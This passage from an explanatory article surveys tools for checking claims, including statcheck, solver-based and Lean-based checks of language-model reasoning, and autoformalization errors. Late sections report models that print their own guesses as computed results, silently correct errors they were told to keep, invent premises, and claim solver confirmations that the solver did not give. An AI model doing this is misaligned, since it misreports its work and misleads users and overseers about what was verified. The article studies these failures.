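Running code does not always help a model check claims against a table. Du, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, compared models that reasoned in words with models that could also run SQL or Python before giving a verdict. Given the basic instructions, GPT-4o correctly judged 90.0 percent of claims about Wikipedia tables with SQL and 87.8 percent without it. On claims from scientific papers, it scored 64.1 percent with SQL and 69.2 percent without it.

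The scientific claims were often hard to put into code. The team examined 20 errors by a version of Qwen3-32B that writes Python and traced 14 to the data, including wrong test labels and claims that used "significant" without defining it. Code has a clearer advantage when a claim specifies exactly what to count.

### Recomputing a p-value with statcheck

Researchers automated checks of reported figures well before capable language models existed. In 2016, Michèle Nuijten and colleagues introduced statcheck, a free program described in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (Nuijten, 2018). It searches an article for results in American Psychological Association (APA) style, such as "t(28) = 2.20, p = .01". It then recomputes p from the test statistic (2.20) and the degrees of freedom (28), without the original data.

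For claim (d), the calculation uses the t distribution with 28 degrees of freedom, which describes how t varies when only chance is at work. A two-sided test counts differences in either direction, so p is the probability that t is at least 2.20 or at most −2.20:

p = 2 × P(T₂₈ ≥ 2.20) ≈ .036

Statcheck also allows for rounding. A reported t of 2.20 could be any value from 2.195 to 2.205, which gives p-values from about .0358 to .0366. The reported .01 is far outside this range, so claim (d) is inconsistent. A one-sided test would give .018, which doesn't match either. A two-sided p of .01 with 28 degrees of freedom would require a t of about 2.76.

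The writer may have mistyped t, p or the degrees of freedom, and the check does not show which. If only p is wrong, the difference is still significant at the usual threshold of .05. Statcheck calls an error a "gross inconsistency" only when the recomputed p falls on the other side of that threshold, as with F(1,23) = 4.5, p = .23, where the correct p is about .045. Statcheck also takes t as given, so it does not check whether the writer computed t correctly or ran the right test on the data.

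Such errors are common in human writing too. Pleunes's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, summarizes the first large study with statcheck, which covered 16,695 psychology articles from 1985 to 2013. About half of the articles contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9 percent contained a gross inconsistency.

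### What statcheck flags wrongly and what it misses

Nuijten reports that statcheck's overall accuracy is 96.2 to 99.9 percent, depending on the settings and on what counts as an error. These figures cover only the results statcheck could read, which in the validation study were 685 of 1,120, or 61.2 percent. Most of those 685 were consistent, which also raises the accuracy figure. With the default settings, statcheck flagged 60 results. Under the more lenient definition of an error, 26 of those flags were false alarms. Under a stricter definition, which counts impossible entries such as "p = .000" as errors, only eight were.

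Some false alarms come from legitimate adjustments. Researchers who run three tests may multiply each p-value by three to allow for the extra chances of a fluke, and the result no longer matches the reported t statistic. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, Schmidt (2016) argued that flagging such results was a serious flaw in statcheck. Nuijten's team later looked at articles that mentioned these corrections and linked 97 of 798 inconsistencies (12.2 percent) to them. Such a correction could not explain claim (d), because it makes p larger and the reported p-value is too small.

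Statcheck has an optional setting that accepts a one-sided p-value if words such as "one-tailed" appear anywhere in the article, even if they describe another test. In the validation study, this setting removed some false alarms but made Statcheck miss five real errors.

In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024) ran statcheck on 187 short test strings and listed 21 kinds of entry that it missed. It skipped "t(12)=1.2; p=.34" because of the semicolon and "t[12]=1.2, p<.05" because of the square brackets. It also skipped results that report an effect size between t and p, as many journals now recommend. Many typing errors also break the expected pattern, so statcheck misses mistakes that a spellchecker should catch. If the shop note had a semicolon after 2.20, statcheck would not flag claim (d).

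Böschen concludes that no one should use statcheck to check a single manuscript or a whole literature. The test strings don't show how often each format occurs in real articles, and Böschen develops a competing extraction program. But the 61.2 percent in the study by statcheck's developers confirms that the problem is large, even in psychology, where APA style is standard.

The developers had already responded to similar concerns from the German Psychological Society, which worried that statcheck's error rates were unknown. Their *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016) described statcheck as a tool for results in APA style and defended its use within known limits. Nuijten and Wicherts (2024) later found, in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline in statistical-reporting inconsistencies*, that inconsistencies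 fell considerably faster in journals that used statcheck than in comparable journals that did not. Böschen, commenting on an earlier version of that study, objects that many results pass only because statcheck does not recognize them. Authors could therefore reduce flags by changing how they format results as well as by correcting their numbers. A tool that reads 61 percent of results can still find many real errors, as long as no one assumes that unflagged results are correct.

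### Extraction by language models

A language model can find results that do not fit a fixed pattern. Pleunes had GPT-4o-mini read articles in 500-word segments, overlapping slightly so that no result was lost at a boundary. For each test, the model recorded the test type, degrees of freedom, test statistic, reported p-value and whether the test was one-sided. Python code then recomputed the p-value. The script analysed each article three times and kept the most frequent output.

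It found 98.4 percent of the results and classified 97 to 99 percent of them correctly. It also found five results that the human coders had missed. The detection rate is not directly comparable with statcheck's 61.2 percent, because Pleunes left out eight articles whose tables were missing from the web version. Even so, the test suggests that the fixed format is no longer the main obstacle.

A model can invent a result or silently correct a typing error before the calculation begins. Pleunes therefore checked that every result not on the human coders' list actually appeared in the article.

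### Impossible means and the GRIM test

The GRIM (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means) test checks whether a reported average is possible. If 28 customers rate a shop in whole numbers from 1 to 7, their ratings add up to a whole number, so the average must be a whole number divided by 28. Suppose a report gives an average of 3.45. A total of 96 gives 3.43 and a total of 97 gives 3.46, so no set of ratings produces 3.45. The average, the number of customers or the description of the data must be wrong. For averages reported to two decimals, the test works only with fewer than 100 people, because with 100 or more every two-decimal average is possible.

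GRIM's arithmetic is simpler than statcheck's, but the numbers it needs are harder to extract. A t-test is usually reported in one place with all its numbers, whereas an average may be in a table, the sample size in the methods section and the rating scale in an appendix. When Pleunes tried to automate GRIM with a language model, the script found few of the cases it should have. It often failed to connect information from different parts of a paper, and the model had trouble identifying which averages came from whole-number data.

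## Checking deductions and mathematical arguments

A calculator can recompute a percentage, but a deduction such as claim (b) contains no value to recompute. To verify it, a solver has to rule out every situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. There may be infinitely many situations, so the solver can't rely on checking them one by one.

### Testing entailment by refutation

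The solver adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a situation in which all the statements are true. Any such situation is a counterexample, and if none exists, the premises entail the conclusion. Logicians call this proof by refutation. Under the bonus rule in the shop note, claim (b) passes because the rule, sales of 552 and "this shop does not get a bonus" cannot all be true.

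Now suppose the company's actual rule requires sales over 500 in two months running. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the sales in the two months and let *B* stand for "this shop gets a bonus". The solver receives:

- if *s*₁ > 500 and *s*₂ > 500, then *B*
- *s*₁ = 480
- *s*₂ = 552
- not *B*

This time the solver finds a situation that fits all four formulas, with sales of 480 and 552 and no bonus. An if-then rule is broken only when its condition is true and its result is false. Sales of 480 do not meet the condition, so the rule still holds, and claim (b) is not entailed. The counterexample also shows the manager that the argument fails because the first month's sales were too low.

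Nor is it contradicted. If the solver replaces "not *B*" with *B*, it can satisfy those formulas too. To contradict the claim, the rule would have to state that shops get a bonus *only* if they sell over 500 two months running. Running both tests separates four cases:

| Premises with the opposite of the claim | Premises with the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot all be true | Can all be true | Entailed |
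| Can all be true | Cannot all be true | Contradicted |
| Can all be true | Can all be true | Left open |
| Cannot all be true | Cannot all be true | The premises conflict |

A system that runs only the first test can't detect the last case, in which the premises conflict. Conflicting premises entail every statement, because no situation makes them all true and so no counterexample can exist. If someone entered both the note's 480 and a ledger's 498 as the sales for the same month, the solver would pass both claim (b) and its opposite under any rule.

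*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the theorem prover Vampire to check reasoning written by language models. Vampire derives consequences from the premises and the negated conclusion until it reaches a contradiction. In first-order logic, the language of "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if", every conclusion that follows from the premises has such a proof, and a prover with unlimited time would find it. When the conclusion does not follow, the search may never end, so provers need a time limit.

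### Right answers from faulty steps

A model can reach a correct conclusion even if some of its steps are wrong. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o both reached the correct answer to a puzzle, but two of GPT-3.5-Turbo's steps introduced unsupported information and another contradicted the premises. Its sound steps were not enough to establish the conclusion.

The MATP system tests each step of an argument against the premises, then looks for a set of correct steps that together entail the conclusion or its opposite. This catches answers in which a model lists true but irrelevant facts and then gives an unsupported conclusion. Across 10,830 pieces of reasoning from ten models, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote more coherent arguments than general models with similar accuracy.

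MATP works as a research tool but not as a checker for new answers, because it uses the known solution. It translates the whole problem again if its verdict on the conclusion disagrees with that solution. It also discards sentences with words such as "possible" or "not necessarily", and its puzzles state every premise, whereas ordinary reasoning leaves many out.

### VeriCoT and the missing premises

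VeriCoT, from Amazon and the University of Pennsylvania, tries to supply these premises. It takes a finished piece of reasoning and processes each step in turn:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, reusing terms from earlier steps where it can. If the step needs a new term, such as a person's age, the model defines one and tries again, up to three times. If this fails, VeriCoT marks the step untranslatable.
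2. Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts the formulas accepted so far. If it does, VeriCoT records a contradiction.
3. Z3 tests whether the accepted formulas entail the new one. If they do, VeriCoT accepts the step.
4. If the accepted formulas leave the step open, a language model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with what it has accepted, and Z3 repeats the entailment test with the rest. If the step still does not follow, VeriCoT marks it ungrounded.
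5. As an option, a language model judges the new premises. It decides whether the document supports a premise taken from it, and whether a common-sense premise is acceptable in context.

The example about Charlie, who is at most 18, continues with a question about benefits. The model reasons that a child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies. No accepted formula entails this, so VeriCoT searches the source document and finds a broader rule that covers children under 21. The step follows from that rule, and the conclusion that Charlie qualifies then needs no further premises.

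VeriCoT's weak point is the premises that the language model supplies. The model searches for them starting from the step that needs support, so it can generate a premise that makes the step pass. In the first step of the example, "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob", the supplied premise is identical to the step. This is harmless here because the question states both facts, but the step would also pass Z3's check if the premise were invented.

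Claim (b) could pass in this way under the two-month rule. Z3 would reject the premise that both months' sales exceeded 500, because it conflicts with the sales figure of 480. But it would accept the premise "shops that run an advertising campaign also get the bonus", which conflicts with none of the given facts. The claim follows from that premise and the fact that the shop ran a campaign. Only the model that judges premises could then prevent the claim from passing.

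Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT proves only that the formalized reasoning follows from its premises, not that the premises are correct. The premises can't practically be left out, because at most 3.3 percent of the reasoning passed when the researchers switched off the premise search. The table shows how a language model rated the supplied premises, in percent.

| Test | Source premises that the source supports | Common-sense premises that are acceptable | Common-sense premises that the step needs |
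|---|---|---|---|
| SARA (tax law) | 93.5 | 83.9 | 77.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 87.3 | 93.0 | 81.1 |
| ProofWriter (artificial rules and facts) | 96.4 | 90.5 | 77.4 |

These ratings are high for single premises, but a conclusion may depend on several. If errors were independent and occurred at the tax-law rate, an argument that used four common-sense premises would include at least one unacceptable premise about half the time. The ratings also come from a language model, which may find the same things plausible as the model that proposed the premises. VeriCoT's clearest benefit is that it writes out the premises for a person to read.

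### Feedback and training with VeriCoT

When reasoning fails a check, VeriCoT can prompt the model to revise it, supplying the original steps, the formulas, the added premises, the type of error and any counterexample from Z3. When Feng and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of reasoning that passed every check rose by 14.9 percentage points on ProofWriter, 8.1 on BioASQ and 10.0 on SARA.

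Accuracy hardly changed, going from 75.8 to 74.1 percent on ProofWriter, from 81.4 to 82.0 on BioASQ and from 80.0 to 81.4 on SARA. So the feedback mostly led the model to justify its answers in a form that VeriCoT could verify. That helps readers inspect the argument, but a higher pass rate after revision is not evidence that more answers are correct. Adding the premise judge's comments to the feedback made little difference.

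The team also used VeriCoT to choose training data for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one copy on randomly chosen reasoning by Claude and another on reasoning that had passed VeriCoT and the premise judge. The copy trained on checked reasoning scored 51.1 percent on ProofWriter and 79.7 percent on BioASQ, compared with 47.3 and 78.5 percent for the other copy. Selecting the data this way doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the method is useful for questions without an answer key.

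A further round of training taught the model to prefer reasoning that passed over reasoning on the same question that failed. This raised the pass rate by about four points on both tests. Accuracy again changed by less than a point, up on ProofWriter and down on BioASQ.

### LogicTrack: checking before the next step

VeriCoT starts only when the reasoning is complete, and by then one bad step may have misled all the later ones. *LogicTrack*, from September 2026, checks each step before the model writes the next. The model has to state the background knowledge behind a step along with its conclusion, so the system does not need to search for premises afterwards. Each step then receives a score:

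score = λ × *F* + (1 − λ) × *V*

*F* is 1 if the step's premises are consistent with one another and each either comes from the problem or is acceptable common sense. Otherwise it is 0. *V* is 1 if the solver finds that the premises entail the conclusion, 0 if they contradict it or the formula is malformed, and between 0 and 1 if the result is undecided. The weight λ sets how much *F* and *V* each count. If the step's score or the running average is too low, the model receives the error and rewrites that step.

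The partial credit avoids penalizing a sound step that is too hard for the solver, but it may also benefit an unsupported step. Claim (b) under the two-month rule is neither entailed nor contradicted, so it would probably receive partial credit, and whether it was kept would depend on the thresholds.

The team tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning questions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 54.3 to 79.9 percent. Its accuracy, averaged across the sets, rose by 6.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for GPT-5-nano and 0.6 for Gemini 2.5, which started with the highest accuracy. Reasoning can evidently become more checkable without producing more correct answers. On the FOLIO logic questions, the share of Gemini's steps that the solver did not verify fell from 75.6 to 27.8 percent, but its accuracy also fell slightly. On the tax questions, its unverified share rose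 from 55.0 to 68.4 percent.

A test on the tax questions suggests that much of the gain in accuracy did not require a solver. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose by 10.7 points using only the premise score *F*, which comes partly from a language model's judgement, and by 12.9 points using either the solver score *V* alone or both scores. With Llama-3.1-8B, the premise score alone did slightly better than the solver score alone. But the solver score did far more than the premise score to make the steps verifiable.

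The researchers also trained small models on about 6,000 examples in which a faulty step is followed by a backtrack marker and a corrected step. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 68.1 percent of questions correctly without a solver, compared with 56.8 percent when it used LogicTrack live. But fewer of its steps passed the solver than with live checking, so someone who needs verified reasoning would still need the live checks.

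### Safe: mathematical steps in Lean

Mathematical arguments often need facts that are awkward to give an SMT solver, such as properties of all whole numbers. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, ACL 2025) states each step of a model's solution as a small theorem in Lean and tries to prove it.

In one problem, *n* leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7. The model's solution replaces the product with 4 × 6 × 1. GPT-4o turns this step into a theorem stating that, for any such *n*, the two products leave the same remainder. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, proves the theorem by showing that the three factors leave remainders of 4, 6 and 1, and Lean accepts the proof. The prover gets up to 16 attempts, and faulty ones do no harm because Lean rejects them.

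Liu and colleagues ran this procedure on 43,652 steps written by Llama 3.1 for competition-style problems:

| Outcome | Steps | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepted a proof | 25,017 | 57 percent |
| The step became a theorem, but the prover found no proof | 5,792 | 13 percent |
| GPT-4o decided that no check was necessary | 10,049 | 23 percent |
| The step did not become a valid theorem | 2,794 | 6 percent |

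The prover thus succeeded on 81 percent of the theorems it received. When it fails, the step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may not be good enough to find a proof. Refuting a step would require proving its negation, which is not one of Safe's four outcomes.

Whether a step is proved is also only loosely related to whether the final answer is right. Of the steps with a proof, 56.7 percent belonged to solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 40.4 percent of those for which the prover failed. A correct step can appear in a wrong solution because the mistake may be in another step. A proof also depends on its premises. In a problem about a shirt sold for $14.40 at 60 percent off, the theorem assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original and concludes that the original was $36. Lean checks the arithmetic but not the 0.4, which GPT-4o supplied. If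 GPT-4o had misread the discount and written 0.6, Lean would have accepted a proof that the original price was $24.

Because single outcomes are noisy, Safe uses a very small neural network to turn the sequence of outcomes for a solution into a score. It combines this score with one from a process reward model, a language model trained to estimate whether the steps so far are likely to lead to a correct answer. The system generates five solutions and picks the one with the highest combined score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

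| Method | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 49.1 | 76.9 |
| Majority vote of five | 50.5 | 78.9 |
| Best of five by the Lean outcomes | 55.1 | 78.9 |
| Best of five by the strongest reward model | 58.1 | 79.8 |
| Best of five by Safe | 60.0 | 80.4 |
| At least one of the five correct | 70.8 | 87.8 |

The Lean outcomes alone did worse than the best reward model, but adding them to a reward model helped. With GPT-4o, the combination beat the reward model by only 0.6 points and required four to eight times as many model queries per step. Newer provers would probably leave fewer steps without a proof. On lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, the leading system has solved 264 hard problems.

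### New theorems with machine-checked proofs

By 2026, AI systems were writing complete Lean proofs of new results. Safe checks steps separately, so it can pass a solution whose steps are all correct but don't lead to the answer. Lean's kernel checks each step of a complete proof and whether the steps together prove the stated theorem. Tools can also list every axiom the proof uses, so a model can't add a convenient premise unnoticed.

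The best-known example concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices the standard way takes about *n*³ multiplications, and cleverer methods need fewer. The *exponent* is the smallest power of *n* that such methods can approach. Decades of work had shown that it is at most about 2.371, and many researchers expected it to be 2. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4.

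*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the statement that OpenAI formalized. It covers programs made of a fixed list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each counted as one unit. Their output must equal the matrix product as an exact algebraic identity. According to the theorem, the exponent for such programs is 9/4 over every field (a number system with the usual four operations, such as the fractions or the real numbers).

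The written paper proves more than Lean has checked. It also allows division, and it shows that at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions are needed for every size *n* from 2 upwards. Allowing division makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that programs over infinite fields can do without it. The minimum for each particular size, however, depends on the written argument alone.

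Readers can see what Lean has established without reading the proof, because OpenAI put the definitions and the theorem in a short separate file. The file is formatted for Comparator, a tool that checks whether a proof establishes exactly that theorem from Lean's three standard axioms. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports an independent rebuild of the proof's 257,771 lines, which two separate checking programs accepted.

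Other AI results have only partial formalizations. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* uses about 6,300 lines to formalize a lower bound on a quantity from combinatorics, based on a proof by GPT-5.4 Pro. Getting the exact growth rate also requires an upper bound by two mathematicians, which the project does not formalize. One AI system can also check another's work. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover*, the company's system formalized an OpenAI model's disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

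Many AI-generated proofs are still not formalized. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of new results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems, 42 percent of them with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Maier notes that the three withdrawn papers had not been formalized and failed because of a sign error, the sort of mistake Lean would have caught.

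A Lean proof does not have to explain its result, so people still write their own explanations. OpenAI published the faster multiplication method in October, before the proof that it cannot be improved on. Several researchers soon proved the same bound themselves, and Shpilka (2026) explained the method for human readers in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

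### Whether strong models still need a solver

A model that reasons well might not need a solver for everyday deductions. Wang and colleagues, writing in the *Neurosymbolic AI* journal, tested this under matched conditions. Each model either reasoned in words or translated the problem for a solver, with one attempt and no repairs or voting in either case.

On standard tests, using a solver added less than one percentage point on average. The largest gain was 2.2 points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ProofWriter. On ordering puzzles, all four leading models did slightly worse with a solver, because they sometimes defined the same property twice in their translations. In 2023, Logic-LM scored about 12 points higher than GPT-4's own reasoning on the same kinds of test, but most of that advantage has gone because the models improved.

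The solver still helped with long deductions. The two approaches performed almost equally on problems of up to five steps, but the solver led by about 5 points at six to nine steps, 8 points at 10 to 13, and 14 points at 14 to 17. As the researchers added more irrelevant rules, the score for reasoning in words fell from 83.0 to 77.0 percent, while the solver version's fell less, from 86.7 to 83.7 percent. The solver version also did worse on longer problems, because the model had more to translate and made more mistakes.

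These long problems are artificial, and their simple, unambiguous sentences are unusually easy to translate, which favours the solver. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues discarded problems on which a language model's direct answer differed from the solver's, which may have removed some of the hardest cases for unaided reasoning. The leading models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones can probably handle longer deductions before they need help.

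Usmanova and colleagues reported newer results in July 2026, but on a small model, Claude Haiku. With SymStep, it solved 12 of 14 logic puzzles, compared with none using ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The zero may be unreliable, because the team found that their program for reading answers needed correction before they could trust the comparison scores for a larger model. When SymStep also gave hints, Haiku solved all 14. After each accepted step, a hint names the undecided item with the fewest remaining options, for example "Blake's drink must be coffee or juice".

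When the researchers tested the two features separately, the model solved every puzzle with hints alone and 72 percent with checking alone. It seldom made a false deduction once it knew where to look. On six scheduling puzzles, SymStep solved five without hints and four with them, perhaps because the hints interrupted an order that the model would have followed anyway. The model solved all eight arithmetic word problems by reasoning in words, so neither hints nor checks could improve its score.

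## Testing whether the formula says what the sentence said

Under the company's actual rule, a shop gets a bonus if it sells over 500 in two months running, so claim (b) does not follow from sales of 480 and 552. Suppose the model that translates the rule leaves out "two months running" and writes "if *s*₂ > 500, then *B*". The solver correctly reports that this rule and *s*₂ = 552 entail *B*. The false claim passes, and nothing in the solver's output shows that a condition is missing.

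A solver can compare a formula with another formula, but not with a sentence. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains why. Every formula allows some situations and excludes others. A faithful one allows exactly the situations the writer of the sentence had in mind, and only the writer knows what those are. The company's rule allows a shop to sell 480 and then 552 without getting a bonus. The shortened formula excludes that situation, so the solver never finds the counterexample.

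A translation error that makes a premise exclude too much lets false claims pass, and one that makes it exclude too little causes the solver to reject claims that do follow. The effect is reversed for the claim under test, which passes more easily the less it excludes.

### Kinds of formalization error

In the examples below, *s* is a shop's monthly sales, *c* is its number of complaints and *B* means that it gets a bonus.

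| Error | Sentence | Faulty formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | Shops with sales over 500 and no complaints get a bonus. | if *s* > 500 or *c* = 0, then *B* | Either condition is enough. |
| Wrong quantifier | No shop with complaints gets a bonus. | for some shop, *c* > 0 and not *B* | Other shops with complaints can get one. |
| Wrong direction | Only shops with sales over 500 get a bonus. | if *s* > 500, then *B* | A minimum requirement becomes a guarantee. |
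| Dropped condition | Shops with sales over 500 two months running get a bonus. | if *s*₂ > 500, then *B* | One good month is enough. |
| Invented premise | The shop ran a campaign. | the shop ran a campaign, and any shop that runs one gets *B* | The claim passes on a rule that nobody stated. |
| Contradictory premises | Sales were between 480 and 552. | *s* < 480 and *s* > 552 | No situation fits, so every claim passes. |
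| Empty claim | This shop gets a bonus. | *B* or not *B* | The claim passes whatever the premises are. |

Statements that exclude little or nothing are common. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined machine-written specifications for short Java programs. A specification states which inputs a program accepts and what conditions its output must meet, and a verifier tries to prove that the program satisfies it. Among the specifications that passed, 22.7 percent put no condition on the output. Only 35.6 percent both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

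The formal language can also give familiar symbols an unfamiliar meaning. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, and division by zero gives zero. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) found many statements at risk of changing meaning in this way. A translator who used natural numbers for sales could get a valid proof that sales changed by 0 when they fell from 552 to 480.

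### Translators that correct or answer the problem

A model that translates a claim can usually also assess whether the claim is true, and that assessment can affect the formula. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so the overall error rate of about 3 percent understates the rate for false claims, which a checker is supposed to catch. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose dimensions did not match. Lean rejected statements containing these slips, so the system revised the statements until Lean accepted them. This removed the students' mistakes, even though the designers had told the model to preserve them.

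A model can go further and solve the problem itself. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) asked six models to turn scheduling problems and logic puzzles into programs that would find the answer. Some programs contained no constraints or search and simply printed an answer the model had already worked out. Running such a program returns the model's own guess as if it were a computed result. The researchers read 160 samples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's samples were mainly about writing the program, and in most of the others the model tried to solve the problem directly.

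Wrong answers more often came from simple misreading. In a hand check of 80 examples, most errors of meaning came from constraints the model wrote incorrectly, for instance by treating a start time as an end time. Such programs run without producing an error message.

### Unstated assumptions in contracts

Even with a careful translation, a solver may be unable to confirm a conclusion that a competent reader would accept. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues measured this on real confidentiality agreements in *Know Your Limits* (June 2026). Each question pairs a contract clause with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the clause entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

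The existing labels reflected how lawyers read contracts, so the researchers relabelled several hundred examples by strict logic. They changed 71 labels from "entailed" to "neutral", which their totals imply was about a third of the original "entailed" labels. In one example, the clause lets a recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. A lawyer would probably accept this, but it follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Two annotators disagreed on 19 percent of labels, mostly over whether a statement needed an extra assumption.

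Five models then answered 610 questions. The researchers had written some of these by adding the missing assumption. Each model either classified the pair directly or translated it for Z3. The last two columns give the share of all questions on which the method labelled a neutral statement as entailed.

| Model | Correct, direct | Correct, solver | Wrongly entailed, direct | Wrongly entailed, solver |
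|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% | 12.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% | 25.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 42.1% | 30.4% | 11.3% |

Using the solver more than halved the number of unsupported "entailed" verdicts for every model, but only Claude became more accurate overall. The others lost accuracy partly because the solver returned "neutral" for many statements that did follow, and partly because the code these models wrote was often unusable. After three repair attempts, 28.7 percent of Llama's translations and 23.6 percent of DeepSeek's still gave no usable result and were counted as errors.

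The researchers also asked each model to work out the solver's verdict from the formulas. All five models sometimes reported a definite verdict when Z3 returned "neutral" for the same formulas. This happened in 15.3 percent of cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5 percent with Qwen, which fell to 28.6 percent when unusable inputs were excluded. A model's statement that "the solver confirmed this" is therefore weak evidence without a record that a solver ran.

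These results show a problem that more accurate translation would not solve. The solver can pass the inference about purposes only if someone adds the premise that the agreement states them. Each added assumption lets the solver settle more claims, but each pass then gives less assurance because it depends on more material that the contract does not contain. When told to write out the necessary assumptions, some models invented them. One clause only required a party to return materials on request, but the translation added permissions and duties that would survive the end of the contract. VeriCoT's premise search carries the same risk, as does letting models add premises after a failed proof.

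The researchers suggest that the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would change a "neutral" verdict, and that a lawyer then accept or reject them. A person would then have chosen the assumptions knowingly, though they could still be false.

### Comparing several translations

A solver can help catch mistranslations by comparing several translations of the same sentence, as VERGE does. If one translation of the bonus rule drops the two-month condition and another keeps it, the solver can also produce a case that one allows and the other rules out, such as sales of 480 and 552 with no bonus. A person can judge that case without reading either formula. But the comparison misses any mistake that all the translations share, and using different models to translate helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

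A related test works for problems that have exactly one answer. If Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports that this test flagged 5.4 percent of machine-translated statements. Two model judges both rated 83.1 percent of the flagged statements unfaithful and 7.6 percent faithful. When the researchers told the judges that two answers had passed, the judges reversed their rating of every statement they had called faithful. The test misses any formal statement whose only answer is wrong.

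### Translating the formula back into words

A person who cannot read formulas can still check one if it is translated back into ordinary language. If the translation reads "a shop gets a bonus if it sells over 500 in the second month", a manager can see that a condition is missing.

The process can also run without a reader. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a system that turns a formula into words and back into a formula, then compares the two formulas. When they differ, the system finds the translation step that failed and repairs only that step.

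*FormalRx* (2026) warns that back-translation by a language model can hide the original error. The model may recognize the intended rule and write "two months running" even though the formula does not contain that condition. Agreement is also poor evidence if the back-translation faithfully copies a mistake from the first translation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) therefore compares the texts clause by clause in both directions, which makes a missing condition easier to find than asking a single question about overall equivalence does.

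Using fixed rules to translate a formula into prose avoids silent correction, because the rules can only express what the formula contains. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) uses such rules to turn formal mathematics into readable prose. Someone still has to compare that prose with the original sentence.

### Trying the formula on examples

Concrete cases are often easier to get right than general rules. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (IJCAI 2025), Raza and Milic-Frayling apply this idea in a method called Semantic Self-Verification. After translating a problem, the model writes two examples for each condition, one that the condition should allow and one that it should forbid. The solver then checks whether the formula allows the first and forbids the second.

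In one of their problems, technicians repair radios, televisions and VCRs, and Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty translation stated only that there is *some* type they do not both repair. The model gave an example that the original sentence rules out, in which both repair televisions. The solver found that the faulty formula allowed this example, so the formula failed the test. The correct formula, which covers *every* type, passed.

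The method marks an answer as verified only if all the examples pass and the program meets some basic conditions, such as returning a single answer. With GPT-4, it verified 21.7 percent of answers to law school admission puzzles, 25.0 percent on the FOLIO logic questions and 75.2 percent on ProofWriter. Every verified answer was correct once the researchers had fixed errors in the test labels. They found these errors by examining cases where the method's answer differed from the label, which could favour the method. For the law school puzzles, however, they confirmed the corrections against the official answers. Only about 50 of these puzzles had verified answers, so the true error rate could still be several percent.

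The weaker GPT-3.5 showed what the test can miss. It verified five wrong answers:

- In two cases the examples were too few to expose the error. One formula treated "nice" and "kind" as the same property, and no example had a person who was one but not the other.
- In one case the model made the same mistake in the formula and the example, turning "Fiona is quiet" into its opposite.
- In two cases the translation contained an extra condition.

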